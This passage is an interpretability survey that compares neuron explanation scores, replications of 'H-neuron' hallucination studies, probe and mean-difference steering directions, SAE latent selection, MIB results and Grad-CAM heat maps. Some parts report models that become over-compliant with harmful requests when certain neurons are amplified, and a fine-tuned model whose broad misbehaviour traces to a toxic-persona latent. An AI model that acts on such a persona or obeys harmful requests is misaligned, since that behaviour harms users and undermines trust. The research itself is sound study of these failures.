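Agreement across datasets is more convincing, because a coincidence in one dataset is unlikely to recur in another. Antverg and Belinkov compared the 100 neurons that Probeless ranked highest for grammatical number in Spanish and in French, and found 70 in both lists. Two random lists would share about 13. A confound present in both languages could still produce this overlap.

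### Sanity checks for explanation scores

Researchers also need to compare descriptions of a single neuron. If a neuron responds to pictures of dogs and cats, a good score should rate "pet" above both "dog" and "animal". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such scores. They illustrate the problem with six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

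| Description | Share of active pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU singles out the right description. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first two scores recall and precision. Gurnee and colleagues use the names the other way round, because they predict the concept from the neuron instead of the neuron from the concept.)

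From this they derived two tests. The missing labels test starts from a correct description and randomly deletes half of its positive labels, which makes the description too narrow. The extra labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sensible score should fall in both tests. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every version of the tests.

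A rare concept makes it easier to see why scores fail. Suppose ten of 10,000 pictures show a flamingo, and a neuron has an activation of 1 on those ten and 0 on the rest.

| Score | Correct labels | Five labels deleted | Ten random labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active pictures with the label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Difference of means | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

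Deleting five labels moves five active pictures into the unlabelled group, but that group has almost 10,000 members, so its average barely changes. In the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, deleting labels lowered the difference of means for only 60% of neurons. Only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve passed. Correlation failed when they computed it on a sample of half top examples and half random ones, a common way to reduce labelling in studies of language models.

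Probeless ranks neurons by the difference of means, so it has the same problem. A neuron that responds to the ten flamingos and just as strongly to ten unrelated pictures has an IoU of only 0.5, but its difference of means is 0.999, almost the same as that of a neuron that responds only to flamingos. A high Probeless rank is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is specific to a rare concept.

Passing the tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose meaning is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They scored every pair of neuron and description, and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81 and the difference of means 0.70.

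Training gives neurons in the last layer a clear meaning, so the scores may do less well on hidden neurons. The tests also assume that label errors are random, so they can't show whether a score would be inaccurate when there is a confound, where the errors follow a pattern that the neuron also follows.

### The hallucination neurons

Other researchers have tested a recent claim about which neurons in language models can be used to predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than one in a thousand MLP neurons can be used to predict whether a model is about to hallucinate. They had the model answer questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, ten times each, and kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong.

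For each neuron *j* and token *t*, they computed the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the MLP's output, relative to the length of the whole output:

$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\|\mathbf{h}_t^{(j)}\|}{\|\mathbf{h}_t\|}$$

They averaged this over the tokens that state the answer, and separately over the other tokens. Then they trained an L1 probe to pick out the answer tokens of false answers from everything else, and called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. In Gemma-3-4B, these make up 0.01% of the MLP neurons, or about 35.

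The control for detection was a probe on an equal number of random neurons. On TriviaQA with Gemma-3-4B, the probe on H-neurons was 76.9% accurate, compared with 62.0% for the probe on random neurons. Across six models and four datasets, the H-neuron probe did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about things that don't exist, where accuracy was 43.1% with H-neurons and 50.6% with random neurons.

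This shows that the selection is better than a random one, which is a weak test for a method that searches hundreds of thousands of neurons. It doesn't show that the neurons respond to hallucination. Questions that a model always gets wrong probably concern more obscure people and places than questions it always gets right, so a neuron that responds to unfamiliar names could be mistaken for an H-neuron. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would remove this confound, but Gao and colleagues discarded the questions with mixed answers.

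Next they multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. With higher factors, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons drive "over-compliance". But they describe no random control for this experiment, so some of the change could come simply from disturbing the model. They also chose the strength of the L1 penalty partly by how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions with the neurons suppressed, so good performance on that test isn't independent evidence.

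Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection held up, with an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA from just nine neurons. The identity of the neurons was much less certain:

- Of 22 H-neurons selected on three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with some neuron outside the selection.
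- When they resampled the training data, the average overlap between selections was 0.45 to 0.69. An overlap of 0.45 means that two sets of ten share about six neurons.
- With an L2 penalty in place of L1, at most a quarter of the H-neurons remained among the top-ranked ones. On one dataset, none did.

This is what one would expect from an L1 penalty when neurons carry similar information.

They also repeated the intervention, this time with random neurons from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

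| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 48.6 |
| H-neurons set to zero | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| H-neurons doubled | 49.0 | 46.7 |
| Random neurons | 48.2 | 50.4 |

These figures give little support to Cavus and colleagues' conclusion that the H-neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. Their significance test compares zeroing the H-neurons with no intervention, not with zeroing random neurons. On TriviaQA, zeroing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and zeroing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of five questions out of 500. In MedGemma, zeroing random neurons changed accuracy more than zeroing the H-neurons did. If the H-neurons caused false answers, zeroing them should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell in both models.

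Other researchers have also been able to use neurons to detect false answers but not to control them. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) zeroed H-neurons in three models, which changed the rate of false answers by 0.19 percentage points, not a significant difference. They also trained detectors in six domains, including law, finance and computer code. The detectors' average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in a different domain.

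Gao and colleagues had found good transfer, but only between sets of factual questions. The six domains include tasks such as judging whether code is vulnerable, where any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. If the model errs more often with one answer than with the other, a probe could do well on such a task by detecting which answer the model gives, but this ability would not transfer to other domains. The poor results across domains may therefore reflect the labels as much as the neurons.

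*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of neurons in tests on medical questions. In the best layer of each of four models, selected neurons beat random ones mainly in sets smaller than about 50, and by about 300 there was no difference. This fits the original result, because Gao and colleagues compared very small sets. On BioMistral-7B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.807 with 500 random neurons, versus 0.769 with the whole layer. Changing the selected neurons was no more useful than changing random ones.

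In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons behind wrong authors, titles, years and other details in references that a language model writes from memory. They used an elastic net with stability selection, which refits the probe on many random subsets of the data and keeps the neurons that come up repeatedly. This addresses much of the instability that Cavus and colleagues found. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, amplifying the selected neurons increased errors and suppressing them reduced errors, while ablating random neurons brought no improvement.

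The neurons Chen and colleagues found are specific to one type of detail. Probes trained on one type had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on that type and 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. A wrong author name is a much narrower fault than hallucination in general, which may be why they could influence it through a small set of neurons. They tested the intervention on only one model, so it needs the kind of replication the H-neurons have had.

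## Choosing directions instead of single neurons

If twenty neurons carry similar information, an L1 probe keeps a few of them almost arbitrarily, as happened with the H-neurons. A direction can give some weight to all twenty, so researchers don't have to choose between near-duplicates. They can calculate the weights from labelled examples, or train an SAE and pick one of its latents.

### Directions from labelled examples

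The simplest direction is the mean difference, μ⁺ − μ⁻, which Bajwa and Poesio used to detect deception. It is also a standard choice for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that contrastive activation addition, a popular method, uses it, as does earlier work on what makes a language model refuse requests. The main alternative is the weights of a linear probe, which can differ a lot from the mean difference because a probe also gives weight to neurons that help it cancel noise.

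Sadeghi and Becker connect them in one formula. If Δ**μ** is the mean difference and **Σ**_W is the covariance of the activations within each class, then

$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda \propto (\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_W + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\, \Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

When λ is very large, the covariance has almost no effect and the direction is essentially the mean difference. As λ shrinks, the direction becomes a probe that best separates the two classes. The natural unit for λ is τ, the average variance per neuron within a class.

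In the earlier example, neuron *x*₁ carries the concept plus noise (*c* + *n*), and neuron *x*₂ carries the noise alone. If *c* is 0 or 1 and the noise has a variance of 4, then Δ**μ** is (1, 0), every entry of **Σ**_W is 4, τ is 4, and the formula gives a direction proportional to (4 + λ, −4).

| λ | Direction, scaled to length 1 | Score of an input |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.71*c* |
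| τ | (0.89, −0.45) | 0.89*c* + 0.45*n* |
| 10τ | (1.00, −0.09) | 1.00*c* + 0.91*n* |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | *c* + *n* |

The top row is ideal for reading the concept because the noise cancels. But if we steer with it, much of the push goes into lowering *x*₂, which has nothing to do with the concept, whereas steering with the bottom row moves only *x*₁.

### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and coauthors introduced a well-known version of the probe direction in 2018, the concept activation vector. They used it to test whether an image classifier's output is sensitive to a concept such as stripes:

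1. Collect images that show stripes and a set of random images.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from one layer's activations. Its weights form the concept activation vector **v**.
3. For each image of a class, such as zebras, compute ∇*F* · **v**, the rate at which the class's output *F* rises as the activations move along **v**.
4. Report the share of zebra images for which this rate is positive.

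The third step computes the attribution of a small steering edit along **v**. The final score keeps only the signs of these attributions, so a concept that matters slightly on every image gets the same score as one that matters a great deal on every image.

A high score can easily arise by chance. If the gradient were the same for every zebra image, any direction would score 0 or 1. Real gradients vary, but they are often similar across images of one class, so a meaningless direction can still score 0.9.

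Kim and coauthors therefore add a test with random concepts. They retrain the vector many times, each time against a new set of random images, and also train vectors for "concepts" made up of random images. The stripes concept passes only if its scores differ significantly from those of the random concepts.

The test doesn't remove confounds. If most of the striped images show animals and most of the random ones don't, every retrained vector may point partly towards animals, and zebras will score high for that reason.

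### Does the best direction for reading also steer best?

Sadeghi and Becker measured reading and steering for 13 values of λ, from τ/1,000 to 1,000τ, and for the mean difference itself. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, at one layer in each of three models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B). For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive words over negative ones.

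A direction can appear to steer well simply because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, they compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on neutral Wikipedia sentences.

In all six combinations of model and concept, reading worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. Across ten layers per model, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the mean difference as the best direction for reading in 59 of 60 cases.

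How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction had 27 to 56% more effect. But that experiment used different texts for the probe and for steering. With matched texts, the advantage shrank in Qwen and disappeared in the other two models.

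The mean difference is therefore a sensible default for steering, though not always the best choice. The result covers directions calculated from this formula, but a probe trained in the usual way, with fewer examples than neurons, can end up with different weights.

Sadeghi and Becker also steered along a mean difference for "unknown", computed from trivia questions the models could and couldn't answer. Among wrong answers that a model rarely repeated when asked again, steering raised the share that became "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points. Among wrong answers it repeated consistently, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. Random directions with the same side effect raised the share by 1 to 9 points for the rarely repeated answers, so most of the change there came from the direction itself. Steering rarely produced the correct answer, even when the model had given it in another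 attempt.

### Input scores and output scores

Labelled examples give one direction per concept. An SAE needs no labels and gives thousands of directions at once, so someone has to choose among them. Even the smallest SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have seven times as many latents per layer as the residual stream has neurons.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that looking at the texts that activate a latent most, which is how most people choose latents, is a poor way to choose them for steering. They propose two scores that separate what activates a latent from what it does to the output.

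Both scores start from the same list ℓ, the 20 tokens that the latent's direction would promote most. The logit lens finds these tokens by treating the direction as though it were the activation vector at the end of the network.

The input score measures whether the latent responds to the words on its own list. For each latent, Arad and colleagues took 20 to 100 texts that activate it strongly and noted the token with the highest activation in each. If *T* is the set of these tokens, then

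$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether amplifying the latent makes the model produce those words. They gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and added ten times the activation of the strongest latent on that prompt to the latent being tested. They then found the token from ℓ that ranked highest among the model's predictions. With *r* for its rank, *p* for its probability and |*V*| for the size of the vocabulary,

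$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and steering raises "hair" from a negligible probability to 0.8, making it the top-ranked token. The output score is then about 0.8. Rank hardly affects the score in practice, because a token with a probability of at least 0.01 can't rank below 100th, so the factor in brackets is at least 0.999. The score is essentially the probability of the best token on the list, and computing it takes one run per latent.

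Two latents from Gemma-2-2B show the difference:

| Latent | Top tokens on its list | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, no. 9508 | "primary", "Primary" | 0.822 | 0.000005 |
| Layer 22, no. 8827 | "hair", "Hair", "hairs" | 0 | 0.808 |

Arad and colleagues steered the model with each latent after the prompt "She saw a". At a suitable strength, the "hair" latent produced a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess". The "primary" latent produced the word "primary" only at high strength, where the model mostly repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

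At medium strength, steering with the same latent produced "She saw a teacher who was responsible for teaching her son." Arad and colleagues count this as no steering effect because nothing in the sentence comes from the list. But without steering, the sentence was about a woman in black clothes, so the latent may well have steered the model towards education. Its output score could be low because its label doesn't describe its steering effect, and it could still be useful for steering.

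They found similar cases among the few latents with high scores of both kinds. For example, one latent whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses". These latents tended to promote words that often follow their top token, rather than the token itself.

### Where the two kinds of latent occur

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each network, input scores were mostly high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both.

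This fits the idea that early layers process the input and late layers prepare the output. However, the output score also favours late latents by design, because it counts only words that the latent's direction promotes directly. An early latent that works through later layers, as the "primary" latent seems to, can change the text without promoting any of the words on its list.

To test whether the output score helps select latents, they steered with each latent after 50 sentence openings and counted how many tokens from that latent's list appeared in each continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding latents at random did not change the average. Keeping only latents from late layers raised it to about 0.8, so depth alone doesn't explain the improvement from using the output score. But the test and the output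 score use the same token list, so a latent that scores high on one will tend to score high on the other.

### The AxBench results

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and coauthors published in 2025, provides a more independent test. A model responds to instructions while being steered towards a concept, and another language model gives each response three scores from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The final score is their harmonic mean.

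In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) asked a model for the French for "good evening" while steering it towards alcohol. It correctly answered "Bonsoir", then warned people to drink responsibly. The ratings were 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, their harmonic mean.

The table gives average scores for two layers of Gemma-2-9B. LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights for each concept, and ReFT-r1 learns a direction from examples of the concept.

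| Method | Source of the score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Mean difference | AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents | AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, unfiltered | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

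Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but this compares their filtered latents with AxBench's published figures. Compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, most of the improvement over AxBench's figures was already present without filtering. They suggest that they may have sampled different instructions, or that the rating model is unstable.

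For the same reason, it isn't safe to conclude that the filtered latents beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31. If this setup gives SAE latents higher scores than the original did, it might do the same for other methods.

AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so filtering out a latent also removes its concept from the average, while the other methods' averages still include the difficult concepts. The filter helps someone who can choose among several latents for a concept, or who needs to know that a latent won't work, but not someone whose only latent for a concept has a low output score. Even with the filter, steering scored about half as high as asking the model to mention the concept.

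### Choosing latents with better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen got good steering results mostly from an association score. They started with posts that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had tagged with labels such as "baseball", rather than starting with a latent and asking a language model to describe it. For every latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted the tag. A latent predicts "baseball" for a post if it is active on more than a fraction *t* of the post's tokens, and they used the best *t* for each pair.

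Their score is a calibrated version of F1. With TP for correct positive predictions, FP for false positives, FN for missed posts and π for the share of posts with the tag,

$$F_1^c = \max_t \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \dfrac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,\text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

Here π₀ is a fixed number that makes scores for common and rare tags comparable. They set it to 0.001, so for a tag on 1% of posts, a false positive counts about ten times as much as a miss. This weighting favours latents that are active mainly on the concept, even if they miss some posts about it. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs.

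Steering with latents from layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B scored close to LoRA's published AxBench results for several of the Stack Exchange sites, but still below prompting. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. This is surprising because Arad and colleagues found that activations are a weak predictor of how well a latent steers.

The two findings may be compatible, because the input score measures something narrower than association with a concept. It measures only whether the token that most activates a latent is on a list of 20 tokens. A latent that is active throughout posts about baseball could score low and still represent the topic well.

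The comparison with LoRA gives the SAE an advantage. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best-matching pairs, and so selected concepts that the SAE happened to represent well, whereas LoRA was tested on the concepts in AxBench. Prompting also scored higher with their labels than with the original ones, which suggests that their concepts were easier. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent.

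Selection seems to account for part of the gain, because the selected latents still steered better than random ones when both had labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. The method did not carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers couldn't steer well with the SAEs available for it.

### Adding neighbouring latents

An SAE often splits one concept across several similar latents, and a ranking may put some of them near the top and others far down. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) presents a method for recovering the ones that a ranking misses. The method goes down an ordinary ranking, and for each latent it selects, it adds those with the most similar directions from a larger pool of candidates, until it has *k* latents. It multiplies each added latent's usual strength by its cosine similarity with the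 closest latent from the ranking.

They applied this to four rankings, in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, on three tasks: avoiding toxic text, changing sentiment, and choosing between conflicting sources of knowledge. The success rate rose in all 24 combinations, but typically by only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was from 80.80% to 85.30%, for the difference-of-means ranking on toxic text in Llama. For the same ranking and task in Gemma, the rate rose from 73.77% to 73.79%.

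Adding neighbours worked better than adding random candidates for all four rankings, so similarity helps, but it is a rough guide to meaning. One of the top latents for toxic text responded to medical test results, and its nearest neighbour, with a similarity of 0.44, responded to punctuation marks. A latent for anger had a much more plausible neighbour, for profanity, with a similarity of only 0.20. Adding neighbours also can't make up for a poor ranking, since they are only as relevant as the latents they resemble.

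### Ranking first, then steering

Trying every latent, the most direct way to choose one for steering, quickly becomes impractical. Testing eight steering strengths on 100 prompts requires generating 800 texts per latent, or about 13 million for a layer with 16,384 latents. A common compromise is to rank all the latents by a score that takes little compute, then steer only with the highest-ranked ones.

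OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined why a language model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as incorrect advice, also began to misbehave on unrelated questions. The researchers ranked SAE latents by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning, then steered with the top ones. The latent with the clearest effect seemed to represent a toxic persona. Steering towards it made the original model misbehave, and steering away from it improved the fine-tuned model.

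The ranking alone could not have shown this, because fine-tuning changes many latents unrelated to the misbehaviour. Steering separates these from the latents that affect it. However, a latent with a large effect is never tested if its activation changes too little to pass the cut-off.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to save work at the second stage by predicting the steering strength needed. They first kept the 300 latents whose activity differed most between potentially harmful requests and neutral text, then dropped those with little effect on the output. For each remaining latent, they found the lowest strength, α*, that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

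They compared this strength with how crowded the latent's surroundings are, measured as the average cosine similarity between its direction and the 50 most similar directions in the SAE. You can calculate this from the SAE's weights without running the model. Latents in crowded areas generally needed less strength. The rank correlation between crowding and α* was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-2B, it was −0.288 at layer 20 and −0.512 at layer 22, but there was no relationship at layer 24. The correlation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, at −0.188 and −0.220 in the two layers they tested.

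Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along one direction also moves the activations along neighbouring directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, steering by 5 along one moves the activations by 2 along the other. When the neighbours also promote refusals, their effects add up. But a latent that needs only weak steering may also be less specific, and the study did not measure side effects.

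Crowding can suggest which latents to test first, but it can't replace the tests. It predicted the order of the latents but almost nothing about the actual strength each one needed, partly because so few strengths were tested. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 87 of the 88 latents that reached the threshold did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5.

### Neurons, latents or learned directions?

Researchers still disagree about which unit to study. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that even the word "feature" can mean a neuron, a direction, an SAE latent or a component of a circuit. Two studies have compared the candidates by intervening on them, and neither found an advantage for SAE latents.

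In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested how well different units capture one step of a model's reasoning. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 doesn't. They run the model on 30 + 47 and copy the values of the units that supposedly represent the carry into the run on 17 + 25. If those units do represent the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such interventions that produce the predicted answer.

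For neurons (here, the individual numbers in the residual stream) and SAE latents, they trained a mask that selects the units to copy. For learned directions, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which starts from random perpendicular directions and adjusts them until the interventions work as well as possible. The table gives the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first four rows are from multiple-choice science questions.

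| Step and model | Learned directions | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, Gemma-2-2B | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) |
| Answer letter, Llama-3.1-8B | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) |
| Answer position, Gemma-2-2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1-8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) |
| Carried one, Gemma-2-2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) |
| Carried one, Llama-3.1-8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) |

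Mueller and colleagues conclude that learned directions work best and that SAE latents are no better than neurons. Averaged over layers, learned directions lead in five of the six rows. At the best layer, neurons beat them in three rows, so learned directions have a smaller advantage for someone who can choose the layer.

SAE latents have a lower average than neurons in every row. This may be because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so copying its latents leaves out whatever it failed to capture. Poor selection of the kind Arad and colleagues describe probably isn't the reason, because the masks were trained on the effect of the intervention.

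The good results for neurons don't show that single numbers in the residual stream mean anything, because the score doesn't penalise a mask for selecting many neurons, and a large enough group can carry almost any information in the layer. The learned directions have a weakness too, since training them to produce the right output can select a dormant pathway, as Makelov and colleagues warned.

The case for neurons inside the MLPs is stronger. Arora and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce and Stanford University, had found that about 200 of them preserve Llama's preference for the correct verb. They scored each group with two measures. If *m*(*C*) is the preference that remains when only the group *C* works normally, *m*(*M*) the preference of the whole model, and *m*(∅) what is left when every unit is held at its mean, then

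$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the group held at its mean and everything else working. An ideal group has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness detects duplicates, because any duplicates outside the group keep it well above 0. The 200 neurons came close to ideal on both measures.

The comparison with SAE latents depended on how Arora and colleagues ranked the units. With integrated gradients, they still needed somewhat fewer latents than neurons. They also tried RelP, which treats some of the network's nonlinear steps as constants when it computes the gradient, for example by fixing the attention weights at their values for the current input. RelP improved the results for neurons more than for latents, which closed the gap. So part of the apparent advantage of SAEs came from a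 ranking method that suited neurons less well.

They also looked at questions that require two steps, such as going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step, and steering these changed the model's answer. This partly answers the objection that a small group of neurons needn't mean anything.

Neurons also have practical advantages. They are part of the model, so using them requires no training and introduces no reconstruction error. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that retraining an SAE on the same model can produce different latents, and argue that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs. A catalogue of latents may therefore describe one SAE as much as the model.

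The main reason to use SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. DAS and the mean difference require someone to name the concept and collect examples first, which the OpenAI researchers could hardly have done for a persona they didn't know about. Researchers who already have labelled examples have less reason to start with an SAE.

Using any of these units also assumes that a concept corresponds to one or more straight lines through the space of activations. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a competition based on MIB, methods that used nonlinear functions did substantially better at locating the steps of a model's reasoning. This may mean that models represent some concepts in a more complicated way. But a flexible function can also compute part of the answer itself instead of finding it in the model, much as a large probe can memorise its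 labels.

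## From selected units to explanation maps

A ranking of channels does little to explain why a classifier labeled a particular photograph a ski resort, so researchers turn the selected units into explanation maps. These are either heat maps of single images or catalogues of units. Both depend on which layer and units the researchers chose, though the finished map rarely shows this choice.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

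Grad-CAM is the best-known way of making heat maps for convolutional networks. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine all the channels of one layer in five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the grid of activations *A*ᵏ for every channel *k* in the layer.
2. Pick a class *c* and compute the gradient of its score *y*ᶜ (the output before conversion to a probability) with respect to every number in those grids.
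3. Average each channel's gradients over the *Z* positions in its grid. This gives the channel's weight, α.
4. Multiply each grid by its channel's weight, add up the grids, and replace negative values with zero.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

In symbols, the third and fourth steps are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

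Suppose a layer has two channels with 2-by-2 grids. The first has an activation of 4 in the top left, zeros elsewhere, and a weight of 0.5. The second has 3 in the bottom right, zeros elsewhere, and a weight of 1. The heat map is

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

Both corners light up, the bottom right more strongly. Displaying only the most active channel would highlight the top left, while displaying only the most heavily weighted one would highlight the bottom right. The second choice matches the hottest point of the full map only by luck. If the first channel had an activation of 8, it would contribute 4, and the most heavily weighted channel would then miss the hottest point.

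Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values to show only what supports the class, since negative positions probably belong to other objects in the picture. The resulting map also hides conflicts between channels. If a third channel had an activation of 2 in the top left and a weight of −1, the top left would add up to zero and look the same as a corner where nothing was active.

Grad-CAM is closely related to the attribution of zero ablation, but it uses the channel's average gradient instead of the gradient at each position. This makes no difference in some networks, such as ResNets. A ResNet averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions and computes the class scores from these averages with a single linear layer, so every position in a channel has the same gradient. The heat map's values then sum to the class score, apart from a constant, before the negative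 values are removed. Class activation mapping (CAM), an older method, works only in networks built like this, and Grad-CAM extends it to others.

### Why the last convolutional layer is the usual choice

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Later layers respond to more meaningful things, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers that follow the last convolutional layer in many networks don't preserve information about position. When the researchers used shallower layers, the maps became worse at distinguishing one class from another.

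The averaged gradient probably explains part of this. An early channel might respond to vertical edges anywhere in a picture of a cat and a dog. Only the cat's edges raise the "cat" score, but the channel has one weight for the whole image, so the map highlights both animals.

The drawback of using the last layer is low resolution. In a ResNet, that layer's grid is 7 by 7, as Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out in *CAMERAS*, while the image is 224 by 224. The network therefore supplies 49 values for 50,176 pixels, and interpolation fills in the rest. A smooth blob on the final picture may look precise, but its outline comes from the enlargement. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dermatologist who needs to see which part of a mole's irregular border influenced the classifier, which a map that highlights the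 whole mole can't show.

Even locating the blob in the image assumes that a position in the last grid matches the corresponding position in the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "a huge leap of trust". The assumption is usually reasonable, because convolutional layers roughly preserve position. But each of the 49 values can depend on a much larger area than the 32-by-32 patch underneath it, so the evidence may lie outside the highlighted patch.

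### Finer maps from the same network

LayerCAM gives every position its own weight, which makes earlier layers usable. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at that position and ignores negative gradients. In the example above, suppose the first channel's gradient is 2 in the top left and 0 in the other three positions, which averages to its weight of 0.5, and the second channel's gradient is 1 everywhere.

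| Method | Top left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|
| Most active channel only | 4 | 0 |
| Most heavily weighted channel only | 0 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 |
| LayerCAM | 8 | 3 |

The hottest corner changes from the bottom right to the top left, because the averaging had diluted a strong gradient at the one position where the channel was active. In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues make maps like this at several depths, from coarse to fine, and combine them.

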